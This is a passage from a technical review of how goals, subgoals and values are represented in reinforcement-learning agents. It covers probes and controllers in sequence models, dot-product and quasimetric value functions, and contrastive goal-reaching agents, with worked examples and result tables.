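| Final layer, second training run | −0.08 | 45.5% |
| Layer 8 | −0.02 | 37.1% |

Large shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages. In the first run, the original instruction lowered the score by 1.40 for opening the top drawer and raised it by 1.24 for putting a bottle on the wine rack. Both shifts exceed the labels' full range of 0 to 1. The probe was trained only on scenes paired with their proper instructions, so a swapped instruction may have moved the features into a region where the probe's score means little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction affects the score but that the probe is not a calibrated measure of success at the instructed goal.

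They also used the probe to choose actions. At regular intervals the program drew 16 candidate movements from Pi0.5, tried each in the simulator for five steps, and carried out the one with the best result. On a task of pushing a plate, this raised the success rate to 44.3 percent, from 33.7 percent for choosing among the candidates at random and 26.7 percent for the policy's default action. It made almost no difference on a task of opening a middle drawer. However, the program also used information from the simulator to choose. It picked a candidate that had already succeeded if there was one, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Without a comparison that uses the simulator's information alone, it is unclear how much the probe contributed. The experiment also doesn't show that Pi0.5 itself uses the probed quantity when it acts, because the selection took place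 outside the model.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, looked for task progress in the same policy and used it to detect failures. They trained a linear probe only on successful attempts. For step t of an attempt lasting T steps, the label was the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T. During a new attempt, a monitor compares the probe's output with the share that would remain in a successful attempt of average length, and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold. If successful attempts average 100 steps, the expected share at step 60 is 0.4, so a probe output of 0.7 means the robot appears to be 30 steps behind schedule.

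On successful attempts in simulation, the probe reached an R² of 0.83. A probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model Pi0.5 was built from, reached 0.69. Training on robot actions seems to make progress easier to read, although much of the information was there without it. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured failure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. In simulation the monitor scored 0.91 over whole episodes, and 0.90 on tasks left out of the probe's training.

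On a real robot, the results varied more by task, from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans (chance is 0.5). The reported average is 0.78, but the six task scores average 0.72. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the pouring score is low because spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations much.

The coffee task also shows how progress differs from expected return. A robot that has poured most of the beans is nearly finished, even if it has already spilled some and cannot succeed. Because the probe learned only from successes, it never had to distinguish such a robot from one that can still succeed. It detects failures that make the robot appear behind schedule but will tend to miss those that don't. Neither robot study edited the activations along a probe's direction to see whether the policy's movements changed.

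## Subgoals inferred by a sequence model that was never told them

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) combines probes with interventions to test whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it. The networks receive no target and learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a hidden series of subgoals. The current subgoal is in neither the input nor the training labels, so the network can only infer it from what the agent does.

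### Agents with a hidden itinerary

The agents must visit coloured cells in a set order, either moving through a gridworld or controlling a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The positions of the colours, walls and agent are random in each episode. Stepping on a colour out of turn ends the episode, so the other colours are obstacles too.

| | Gridworld | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 by 7 cells, 4 walls | 4 by 4 cells, 1 wall |
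| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| One subgoal | Two particular colours in succession | One colour |
| Subgoals per training episode | 3 | 3 |
| Subgoals in the test | 6 | 4 |
| Action | A step in one of four directions | Torques on eight joints |
| Network | Six-layer transformer | Eight-layer state-space model |

A state-space model is a recurrent network that carries a summary of fixed size from one time step to the next.

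In the gridworld, the colours form four fixed pairs: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. In training, only two of the other three pairs can follow a given pair. After 0–1, for example, the agent may move to 4–5 or 6–7 but never to 2–3. The test order is 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3, which is twice as long as any training sequence and uses only transitions between pairs that never occurred in training. The ant's test also uses only new transitions.

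A program computed the shortest routes for the gridworld episodes. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning and gave it hints about which way to go, which the sequence model did not receive. The sequence model learned by minimising

loss = −Σₜ [ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) + λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ)]

where o is an observation, a is an action, and λ sets how much the prediction of the next observation counts. The data contain no rewards and no description of the task.

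### Inferring the subgoal from movement

An example shows why predicting actions should lead a network to infer subgoals. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to be heading for a red cell, four steps to the right, or a green cell, four steps to the right and four up. On the way to red it always steps right. On the way to green it steps right half the time and up otherwise. After n steps to the right, Bayes' rule gives

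P(red | n steps right) = 1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

In this example, an agent has one of two equally likely subgoals. It always steps right under the first and steps right half the time under the second. The probability that it has the first subgoal is 0.67 after one step right, 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three, while a single step up would reduce it to 0. The best prediction of the next action averages over the two subgoals, so after two steps right, the probability of a third is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A network that ignored the agent's past would predict 0.75 and have a higher loss on average.

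Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the current subgoal from the transformer's activation at a single time step. As expected, the probes put more probability on the correct subgoal as an episode went on. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent near the middle of the network, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four subgoals. It stayed high in the later layers, but fell near the output in networks trained for more than 100,000 steps. It may have fallen because the last layer only has to produce the next action, and the same action, such as a step to the right, can serve several subgoals. Longer training may remove distinctions between subgoals that no longer affect the output.

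An accuracy of 50 percent is modest for this task. If all six legs took equally long, an observer who only remembered which colours the agent had visited would be right 71 percent of the time. This observer would know the subgoal for certain while the agent moved from the first colour of a pair to the second, and would otherwise have to guess between two candidates, or four at the start of the episode. The network therefore either loses some of the available information or stores it in a form that a linear probe at one time step cannot read.

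The probes also cannot show whether the network uses its belief about the subgoal. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tests this in transformers trained on sequences produced by interacting agents. It replaces the part of the activation that encodes a belief about an agent with the same part from a different sequence. The network then predicts the next token of that other sequence almost as well as an unedited network predicts the next token of its own sequence, and partial replacements give intermediate predictions. Such beliefs can therefore have a causal role in a network trained only to predict. Kobayashi and colleagues trained an additional component to control the network rather than transplanting beliefs.

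### One matrix for each subgoal

They froze the trained network and inserted a linear controller between two of its layers:

e ← e + U⁽ᵍ⁾e

Here e is the activation at the current time step, a vector of 256 numbers, and U⁽ᵍ⁾ is a matrix for subgoal g. They trained each matrix on expert episodes labelled with their subgoals, so that the network would predict the expert's actions better when the matrix for the current subgoal was active. In the test, they activated the matrices in the order of the new task's subgoals, switching to the next matrix whenever the agent completed a subgoal.

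Bloom and Bailey edited MemoryDT's instruction by moving the activation along one fixed direction. Here the change, Ue, depends on the activation, so the same matrix U can have different effects in different surroundings.

Kobayashi and colleagues report that the controlled networks completed the new sequences with "a high success rate", which they plot without giving figures. Success means finishing the entire sequence, which in the gridworld means reaching twelve colours in a row without touching a wrong one. Without a controller, the same pretrained networks completed a test task about once in a million attempts.

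Each controller therefore works even after a subgoal that never preceded its own in training. The researchers supplied the order of the subgoals, so the result does not show that the network can work it out. In the gridworld, however, one matrix stays active for both colours of a pair, so the controlled network has to turn towards the second colour by itself after reaching the first.

### Where the subgoal is readable and where it is controllable

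Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the controller at different depths, in networks with different numbers of layers. Control worked best near the middle of the network in both environments, although probes on the transformer could decode the subgoal from the middle layers through the last.

They explain the gap by the work that the later layers do. A subgoal lasts for many time steps, and the network needs several layers to turn it into the right action for the present one. A change at mid-depth passes through all of those layers, but a change near the output comes after most of the conversion. With normalisation left out, a controller after the last layer gives

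action logits = W(e + Ue)

where W is the network's output map. This is just another linear function of e. It cannot work out a way round a wall unless the activation already contains the answer. The subgoal can still be readable there because the residual stream retains what earlier layers wrote.

The opposite problem may limit control in the early layers, where later computation can undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a language model along a probe's direction at one layer changed the activations there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the edit covered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. A network that infers a subgoal from the agent's history could similarly replace an inserted subgoal with the one it infers.

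Middle layers are not always the best place for control, though. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering for factual concepts in the language model Gemma-2-2B worked only in late layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the language several models wrote in and found that the best layer varied with the model and the language pair.

Steering can also work where a method for reading activations mostly fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output map to its intermediate activations. When the task was to name capital cities, steering at layer 4 of a Llama model reached 88 percent accuracy. Even at layer 32, the logit lens ranked the correct answer in its top ten only 5.6 percent of the time. The logit lens is a stricter test than a trained probe because it finds only information that is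 already in the form of an output.

The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where a network uses the information. But Kobayashi and colleagues did not derive the controllers from the probes, so the gap they found does not isolate the difference between reading and writing. Transplanting the subgoal representation from one episode into another, layer by layer, would show more directly where the network's own representation affects its actions.

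### Finding the controllers without labels

So far the researchers had to label every time step with its subgoal. They then built a second network, the metacontroller, which learns to produce suitable matrices from unlabelled episodes while the sequence model stays frozen. It describes each controller by a code z of eight numbers, which a decoder turns into a matrix U. At each time step it proposes a new code z̃, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how far to adopt it:

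zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

The old controller stays in place when β is 0 and is replaced by the new one when β is 1. During training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole episode, including future steps, because an agent's first steps may not reveal where it is going. The switch receives only the past. The training loss rewards accurate action prediction and penalises the information that the proposals carry about the episode, which favours codes that remain useful for many steps.

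The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 when the agent moved on to a new subgoal, although the training data didn't mark these moments. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together, the switch usually fired only once, at the start of the episode. They conclude that the frozen model already has a representation that matches the subgoals. In the ant version of this comparison, the sequence model started from its pretrained weights, so the failure there came from continuing to train it, not from a lack of pretraining.

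Kobayashi and colleagues also tested individual codes on the ant. They collected codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them in other layouts at step 30. The ant reached the intended colour in 36 percent of attempts, compared with 23 percent without the intervention. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. The codes have some effect, but most attempts still failed. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that such edits should also be compared with random edits and edits for the wrong target. Kobayashi and colleagues report only the comparison with no edit.

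The codes were noisy but still good enough for further learning. In a method called internal RL, a new policy chooses codes instead of single actions, and the switch determines when it chooses again. This policy learned to complete the test sequences from a single reward at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained model's actions did not succeed within a million episodes, and neither did a version of the metacontroller that had to switch at every step.

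Later work has so far produced more software than results. lucidrains (2025) published *metacontroller*, an open-source version of the method. Contributors have since brought it to an "initial working state" on another gridworld, but the project reports no success rates.

### How much of the routine the controllers supply

A controller trained on expert episodes might activate a routine that the network already has, or it might supply part of the routine itself. The simplest possible controller has the form U = wvᵀ, which gives

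Ue = (v · e) w

The controller measures how far the activation points along v and adds that amount of w. The training procedure allows the controller to supply part of the navigation rule, as when v represents "red is to the left" and w pushes towards a step left. It also allows the controller to set only the subgoal while the network does the navigating. In that case, v represents something present in every activation and w represents "the agent is heading for red".

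The gridworld controllers have a rank of 16, so they combine at most 16 such pairs of directions. This takes about 8,000 parameters per subgoal, compared with about 3 million in the transformer's layers. The ant's controllers have no rank limit, and its observations include the position of each colour relative to the ant, so a linear map could plausibly extract the direction to the target. But a linear map could hardly coordinate the ant's eight joints, so that coordination must come mostly from the network.

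The controllers handled the new sequences better when the sequence model had trained for longer. This is the best evidence that the network contributes more than basic movement, because the amount of pretraining should matter less if the matrices accounted for most of the controllers' success. Predicting observations also helped, and with a very low λ some networks could not be controlled this way at all. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this dependence on predicting observations is specific to their gridworld. If it isn't, the result may not carry over to ordinary decision transformers, which learn to predict only actions.

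Two further tests, neither reported in the paper, would help to separate the explanations. One would apply the subgoal probe to the layers after the controller. If the probe decodes "red" when the controller applies the matrix for red, as it does when the network infers that subgoal by itself, the controller is probably using the network's own representation. The other would replace Ue with its average over many situations. If this constant vector still led the agent to red, the controller could not be supplying a rule that depends on the surroundings.

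Even if the routines belong entirely to the network, activating one selects a behaviour, which might or might not involve planning. The gridworld has more than 10¹⁹ possible starting layouts, and training used at most about 260 million episodes, so the network cannot have memorised a route for each. It could still manage without planning by following a general rule such as "step towards the colour and go round anything in the way". Kobayashi and colleagues compare the routines to the plans other researchers have found in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but they did not look for a representation of the cells the agent was about to cross.

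## Value functions split into a state vector and a goal vector

Kobayashi and colleagues had to use probes to find the subgoals their networks inferred, but another family of agents gives every goal its own vector by design. One network turns the current state into a vector and another does the same for the goal. A simple operation on the two vectors, often a dot product, then gives the value of that state for that goal. Researchers can therefore directly study what the goal vector contributes to the value, without having to search for a hidden value estimate as they would in a decision transformer.

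### A table with states as rows and goals as columns

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a single function V(s, g) that estimates the value of any state s for any goal g. A common choice of value is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is then 1 at the goal and shrinks with every step away from it.

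Their main training method has two stages. They first arrange known values in a table with one row for each state and one column for each goal. They then look for a short vector for each row and each column, so that every entry is close to the dot product of its row vector and its column vector:

V(s, g) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(g)

The length of the vectors is the rank of the approximation. When the rank is low, each state's vector has far fewer numbers than there are states. This stage does not use the states' appearance, so two goals get similar vectors if the values in their columns are similar, even if the goals have little else in common.

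In the second stage, one network learns to output ψ(s) from a description of the state, and another learns to output φ(g) from a description of the goal. The networks can then produce vectors for states and goals that were not in the table. Schaul and colleagues also trained both networks directly on the values, but the two-stage method learned about ten times faster in a grid world with two rooms and deadly lava squares.

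Another test used a maze of four connected rooms. With three numbers for each state and three for each goal, the dot products reproduced the main features of the value maps for five goals. The first number appeared to distinguish the inside of the maze from its corners, and the other two together appeared to identify the room. Schaul and colleagues inferred this interpretation from plots of the numbers and did not test it by changing them.

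They also measured policy quality, which is how well an agent acts on the approximate values, on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal). As they increased the rank, policy quality soon levelled off at optimal, while the error in the values kept falling. An agent only needs to order its options correctly, which takes less information than predicting their values.

In the hardest test, the training goals were all in three of the maze's rooms and the test goals were in the fourth. The state network had been trained on the fourth room as a starting point, and it shared features with the goal network, so some of what it had learned could carry over to goals there. Policy quality on the new goals was 24 percent, which is clearly better than chance but only about a quarter of the way from random to optimal behaviour.

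### A corridor of three cells

A corridor with a left, a middle and a right cell shows what a low-rank approximation keeps and loses. Let the value be 0.5 to the power of the distance. The exact table is then

| State | Goal: left | Goal: middle | Goal: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table is symmetric, so its eigenvectors supply the best factors, and the eigenvalues measure how much each one contributes. They are about 1.84, 0.75 and 0.41. Keeping the two largest, and multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every cell a vector of two numbers. Because of the symmetry, a cell has the same vector as a state and as a goal:

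| Cell | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.736 | 0.612 |
| Middle | 0.872 | 0 |
| Right | 0.736 | −0.612 |

The first number is highest in the middle, and the sign of the second depends on the side. The four-room maze had similar factors, with one number for how central a place was and the others for which room it was in.

The agent compares its own cell with the neighbouring cells and moves to the one with the highest value, or stays if its own is highest. The table lists the values of the left, middle and right cells for each goal:

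| Goal | Exact | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.92, 0.64, 0.17 | 0.54, 0.64, 0.54 |
| Middle | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.64, 0.76, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.76, 0.64 |
| Right | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.17, 0.64, 0.92 | 0.54, 0.64, 0.54 |

At rank 2 the values are wrong by up to 0.24, but every move is correct. At rank 1 the middle cell has the highest value whatever the goal is, so the agent walks to the middle and stops there. A single number can record how central a cell is but not which side the goal is on.

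Larger environments do not always compress this well. In *Shift Before You Learn*, Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) studied a related table, the successor measure, which gives the discounted number of times an agent following a fixed policy will visit each state and action from each starting point. They proved that every singular value of this table (the counterpart of the eigenvalues above) is at least 1/(1 + γ), which is more than one half, so discarding any factor leaves a noticeable error.

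The table becomes much easier to compress if it leaves out the first few steps. In four rooms joined by single passages, an agent that moves at random can soon be anywhere in its starting room but takes much longer to leave it. Dubail and colleagues proved that a rank-4 approximation describes almost exactly where the agent is likely to be after enough steps. The coarse layout of an environment therefore compresses well, unlike the details of nearby transitions. The corridor has the same weakness, since the largest error at rank 2 is in the value of the middle cell when that cell is both the agent's position and the goal. The theorem covers only fixed policies, not the optimal values in the corridor. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) repeats each action for several steps, also to bring the successor table closer to low rank.

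### What the goal vector describes

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose that a goal vector should describe a goal by its temporal distance from every state, rather than by what it looks like. Temporal distance is the number of steps an optimal agent would need to reach the goal. In the corridor, the left goal becomes the list (0, 1, 2), the middle goal (1, 0, 1) and the right goal (2, 1, 0).

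The paper proves two theorems about this description. The first, sufficiency, states that some policy given only the current state and the list performs as well as the best policy given the goal itself. In a deterministic environment, this policy can take the action that leads to the state with the smallest distance in the list. It still has to learn where each action leads, because the list does not include this.

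Under the second theorem, noise invariance, two observations of the same underlying state have the same list. For two photographs of a room in different light, the description therefore leaves out the lighting. The theorem assumes that each observation can come from only one underlying state, and that the agent succeeds if it reaches that state, whatever the observation looks like.

A real environment has too many states for such a list, so Park and colleagues train a dot-product value function and use its goal vector φ(g) as a compressed version of the list. The dot product of φ(g) and any state's vector gives an estimate that depends on the distance, so φ(g) contains an approximation of the whole list. They then train a separate policy that receives φ(g) instead of the goal. The theorems apply to the exact list, and their guarantees hold for the learned vector only as far as it approximates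 that list.

They tested the method on OGBench, a public benchmark in which agents learn from recorded episodes to reach goals in simulated mazes and with a simulated robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent with the same policy-learning algorithm:

| Task | Original goal | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tasks without images | 34 | 41 |
| Arranging two cubes | 35 | 60 |
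| Drawer, window, buttons and cube | 46 | 72 |
| Four-legged robot moving a ball | 47 | 31 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle, from images | 22 | 0 |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle, from images | 65 | 0 |

The failure on the image puzzles probably comes from processing the state and the goal separately. The original policy receives both images together and can compare them square by square. When Park and colleagues made the policy process the two images separately, it also scored 0.

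A further experiment tested the form of the representation separately from its content, using a simplified version of the button puzzle without a robot arm. Each board was described by its exact distances from 64 random boards. Both this description and the original identified every board uniquely, so the distances added no information about which board was the goal. The agent still learned much faster and reached more goals with the new description, because it gave the distances in a form that the network could use easily.

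Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, interpret the same vector as a direction. If the goal is fixed, the value ψ(s) · φ(g) is a linear function of the state vector, and its gradient with respect to that vector is φ(g). The goal vector is therefore the direction in which a change of the state vector raises the value fastest. For a step from s to s′,

V(s′, g) − V(s, g) = φ(g) · (ψ(s′) − ψ(s))

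In the rank-2 corridor, a step from the middle to the left changes the state vector by about (−0.14, 0.61). The dot product of this change with the goal vector is 0.27 for the left goal and −0.48 for the right goal. The first component contributes −0.10 to both dot products, so the difference comes from the second component, whose contribution is positive for the left goal and negative for the right.

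The gradient formula describes how the goal vector enters the calculation. It holds for every dot-product value function, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the environment. As Zemtsov and colleagues acknowledge, the direction is useful only if training has arranged the state vectors so that moving along it brings the agent closer to the goal.

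To score actions, a third network, u(s, a), learns to predict γψ(s′) − ψ(s), the discounted change in the state vector that an action produces. The action's score is u(s, a) · φ(g). If the value function and the predicted change are both exact, this score plus the immediate reward equals the action's advantage, the amount by which its expected return exceeds the policy's average. The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that score highly.

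On 20 OGBench tasks, the full method has a mean success rate of 0.55. A version that uses dual representations and predicted subgoals but trains the policy in the usual way averages 0.10. The geometry accounts for only part of the difference, because removing a training loss that links the values to the action scores reduces the mean to 0.22. Without predicted subgoals, the method averages 0.26, below the 0.32 of a standard algorithm with an ordinary action-value network, although the new method wins on 12 of the 20 tasks. The results show that a goal vector can guide the choice of actions well, provided that other parts of the system keep the values accurate.

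Park and colleagues reported that policies trained directly from the dot-product value were usually worse. They suggested that a vector good enough to describe a goal might leave out details needed for control. For example, a four-legged robot's position in a maze may be enough to describe where it should go, but moving there also requires its joint angles. Their results do not fit this example well, because the direct method won on only one of six tasks, and that task was a maze for the four-legged robot, where it scored 58 percent against 28.

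### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

A route through a waypoint w cannot be shorter than the shortest route, so true distances satisfy the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A dot product does not enforce this. In the rank-2 corridor, the value of 0.17 for going from left to right corresponds to about 2.6 steps, since 0.5^2.6 is roughly 0.17. Each half of the journey has a value of 0.64, which also corresponds to about 0.64 steps, so going through the middle appears to take only 1.3 steps. These distances contradict one another, although the agent still makes every move correctly. With long enough vectors and enough data, a dot product can approximate any set of distances, including consistent ones. Inconsistencies are most likely for pairs of states and goals that the data do not cover.

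Ordinary value networks make a related mistake. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) found in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an MLP that took the state and goal as a joint input gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. In the ring from the first section, cells 3 and 4 are neighbours separated by a wall, and the route between them takes seven steps. A network that gives similar values to nearby positions would value cell 3 as if it were almost at goal 4.

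A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may depend on the direction of travel is called a quasimetric. The two directions have to be able to differ because, for instance, an agent may be able to jump down a ledge but need a long detour to get back up. Some network designs guarantee these properties for any weights. The Metric Residual Network, which Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use, combines two vectors x and y as follows, here for a single group of coordinates:

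d(x, y) = maxₘ max(0, xₘ − yₘ) + ‖x − y‖

The first term includes only coordinates that are larger in x than in y, while the second is the same in both directions. If x is the single number 3 and y is 1, the distance from x to y is 2 + 2 = 4, and the distance from y to x is 0 + 2 = 2. Each term satisfies the triangle inequality, so their sum does too.

The guarantee does not make the distances accurate. *NFTR* (2026) points out that the inequality holds before any training. Consistent distances in such a network are therefore not evidence that it has learned the environment.

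Training can nevertheless use the constraint well. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) describes how QRL (quasimetric reinforcement learning), a method from 2023, does this. QRL maximises the average distance between states and goals while keeping the distance across each recorded step at 1 or less. In the corridor, the steps from left to middle and from middle to right can each have a distance of at most 1. The triangle inequality then limits the distance from left to right to 2, and maximisation raises it to exactly 2, even if no recorded episode covers the whole journey. With enough data and a deterministic environment, QRL recovers the shortest distances.

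Results in mazes show that the triangle inequality helps but is not enough by itself. Yamada and colleagues compared several methods on OGBench data made of short segments, which an agent has to combine into longer routes. The success rates are in percent:

| Method | Built-in triangle inequality | Point robot, giant maze | Four-legged robot, giant maze | Humanoid robot, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
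| HIQL | no | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GAS | no | 71 | 72 | 82 |
| QRL | yes | 59 | 0 | 3 |
| EikHiQRL | yes | 60 | 41 | 63 |
| ReQRL | yes | 81 | 67 | 89 |

QRL does well with a point robot but almost always fails with a legged robot, whose joints the agent must also control. EikHiQRL and ReQRL add predicted subgoals and constrain how fast the learned distance may change as the state changes. EikHiQRL's constraint treats movement in every direction as equally easy. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this constraint and bounds how far the learned distance can exceed the true one. ReQRL, by Yamada and colleagues, instead estimates from the data which movements the robot can produce over several steps and where the maze's boundaries are. GAS links recorded states in a graph instead of using a quasimetric network, and does about as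 well as ReQRL.

How a network learns its distances also affects how often it succeeds. Zheng and colleagues update each distance from a waypoint that may be many steps ahead in the recorded episode. In a giant maze with a humanoid robot, their method succeeded 26.5 percent of the time, while the same network scored 0 when the waypoint was always the next state. In a larger maze that took up to 4,000 steps to cross, their method was the only one of the four they compared that ever succeeded. On a real robot arm, it could place up to four objects in a row, although every recorded episode contained only one task.

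Kang and colleagues tested whether the network design or the training method prevented values from leaking through walls by replacing one at a time. A quasimetric network reduced the leakage even with an ordinary training method, whereas QRL's training method failed with an MLP. This is good evidence that the network design was responsible.

But the quasimetric design often lowered success in tasks with a robot arm. Kang and colleagues got better results by writing the value as the negative distance between a state vector and a goal vector:

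V(s, g) = −‖ψ(s) − φ(g)‖

Different networks produce the state and goal vectors, so a waypoint has one vector as a state and another as a goal, and the triangle inequality no longer has to hold. With this value function, their full method scored highest on 20 of 22 datasets. They conclude that the learned vectors matter more than the quasimetric property. True optimal distances satisfy the inequality, but a network may learn them more easily if its estimates can violate it during training.

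### Stored distances and planning

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) distinguishes three uses of the triangle inequality: building it into the network, using it to update values during training, and using it at run time to join short routes into a longer one. Only the third involves planning a route while the agent is acting.

A value function of the form ψ(s) · φ(g) stores the results of calculations made during training. Schaul and colleagues describe value functions as a way to "cache knowledge". To act, the agent compares the values of the states it could reach in one step, or the scores of the available actions. It does not need to represent later steps, because the value of the next state already summarises them. Many recent agents skip this comparison at run time. Zemtsov and colleagues, for example, use the scores to train a policy that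 outputs an action directly.

In the ring example, a value function that doesn't take the wall's position as input fails when someone moves the wall, just as the lookup table does, even if its distances were perfect before the move. An agent at cell 0 with goal 3 still goes clockwise, because cell 1 still has a higher value than cell 7.

The architecture also restricts what the network can compute. One part receives only the state and the other only the goal, so neither can compute a route between the two, and the dot product that combines their outputs yields a single number. If the state includes a map, the state network could in principle calculate distances to many places at once, but it would have no information about which one the agent is trying to reach.

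This is still more than behaviour selection, because the network represents how far each state is from the goal, and changing that estimate would change the action even if the goal stayed the same. For example, if a researcher raised the value of cell 7 above that of cell 1, the agent would set off in the other direction.

Agents that predict subgoals come closer to planning. In the systems of Yamada and colleagues and of Zemtsov and colleagues, a high-level policy predicts a state several steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. This minimally meets the definition of planning, because a represented future state determines the present action. But the high-level policy predicts one subgoal at a time rather than searching among possible routes. It learns to do this from recorded episodes, with more weight on the subgoals that raised the value most.

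## A contrastive agent that seeks states resembling its goal

In contrastive reinforcement learning, a network learns a state vector and a goal vector without rewards or known distances, by learning to match actions to the states that came after them. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the dot product of the two vectors estimates how likely an action is to lead to a goal.

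Some of these agents find goals that random movement almost never reaches. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced this ability to the agents' tendency to seek states that merely resemble the goal, and tested the explanation by editing the vectors.

### Values from a matching task

From each recorded episode, the program draws a state s, the action a the agent took there, and a state f the agent reached later. The number of steps from s to f is random, and each extra step multiplies the probability by γ. The state f is a positive example for the pair (s, a), and future states drawn for other pairs are negative examples. One network turns the pair into a vector φ(s, a), another turns the future state into a vector ψ(f), and their dot product is the score.

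Bastankhah and colleagues use a loss called backward InfoNCE. Given a batch of pairs and their future states, the networks have to match each future state to the pair that led to it:

loss = −ln [ exp(φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · ψ(fᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sⱼ, aⱼ) · ψ(fᵢ)) ]

For example, if the future state is cell 2 of the ring, a batch might pair it with three steps: clockwise from cell 0, which did lead there; clockwise from cell 4; and anticlockwise from cell 7. If the pairs' scores are 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37. The correct pair gets 7.39/8.76, or 84 percent, of the total, and the loss is 0.17. If the three scores were equal, the loss would be 1.10. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves the loss unchanged, which matters for exploration.

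Bayes' rule shows what the networks should learn. If one pair in the batch is the true source of f and the rest are random, the probability that pair j is the source is proportional to p(f | sⱼ, aⱼ) / p(f). Here p(f | s, a) is the discounted probability of reaching f after the pair, and p(f) is the share of f among all future states. The loss is lowest when the exponentiated scores have these proportions, so the ideal score is

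φ(s, a) · ψ(f) = ln p(f | s, a) − ln p(f) + a constant that depends only on f

To pursue a goal g, the agent sets f = g and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose g makes up 2 percent of all future states, 10 percent of those that follow action A and 1 percent of those that follow action B. Without the constant, A scores ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 and B scores ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. The difference of 2.30 does not depend on how common the goal is overall.

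Eysenbach and colleagues mainly used a simpler loss, which trains the networks to classify whether a state-action pair and a future state match. It yields the same log ratio without the constant. They also derived a version in which the networks match each pair to its future state. The term added to the log ratio can then depend on the action and change how actions are ranked, so they added a penalty that keeps that term nearly constant.

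Bastankhah and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which keeps each score between −1 and 1. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so their networks could not reproduce the 2.30 difference, though they could still rank A above B. A goal that the agent has never reached is a worse problem because it appears in no training example. Its log ratio is undefined, and its score depends on the networks' initial weights and on what they have learned about other states.

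### Skills before the first success

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave agents exactly this kind of goal. In every episode they commanded the same distant goal, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals along the way. They had expected this to work badly, because the score for an unreached goal is meaningless and no part of the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration. Yet the agents solved three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one spiral maze:

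| Task | Average episodes before the first success | Successes with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 | 0 in 600,000 episodes |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 | 0 in 600,000 episodes |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | 15,895 | 0 in 600,000 episodes |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 | 0 in 400,000 episodes |

The robot learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up, before it ever completed the task. It also did things the task did not require, such as flipping the lid over. Once it succeeded regularly, it visited fewer new positions. Agents that practised on a range of goals from easy to hard did worse.

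Liu and colleagues used the single goal only to collect data. They trained the policy on many goals drawn from its past experience, and it performed worse when they trained it on only the single goal. Exploration also suffered when they replaced the dot product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. Keeping the vectors separate therefore seemed to matter, but the experiments did not show why.

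### Resemblance as a reward

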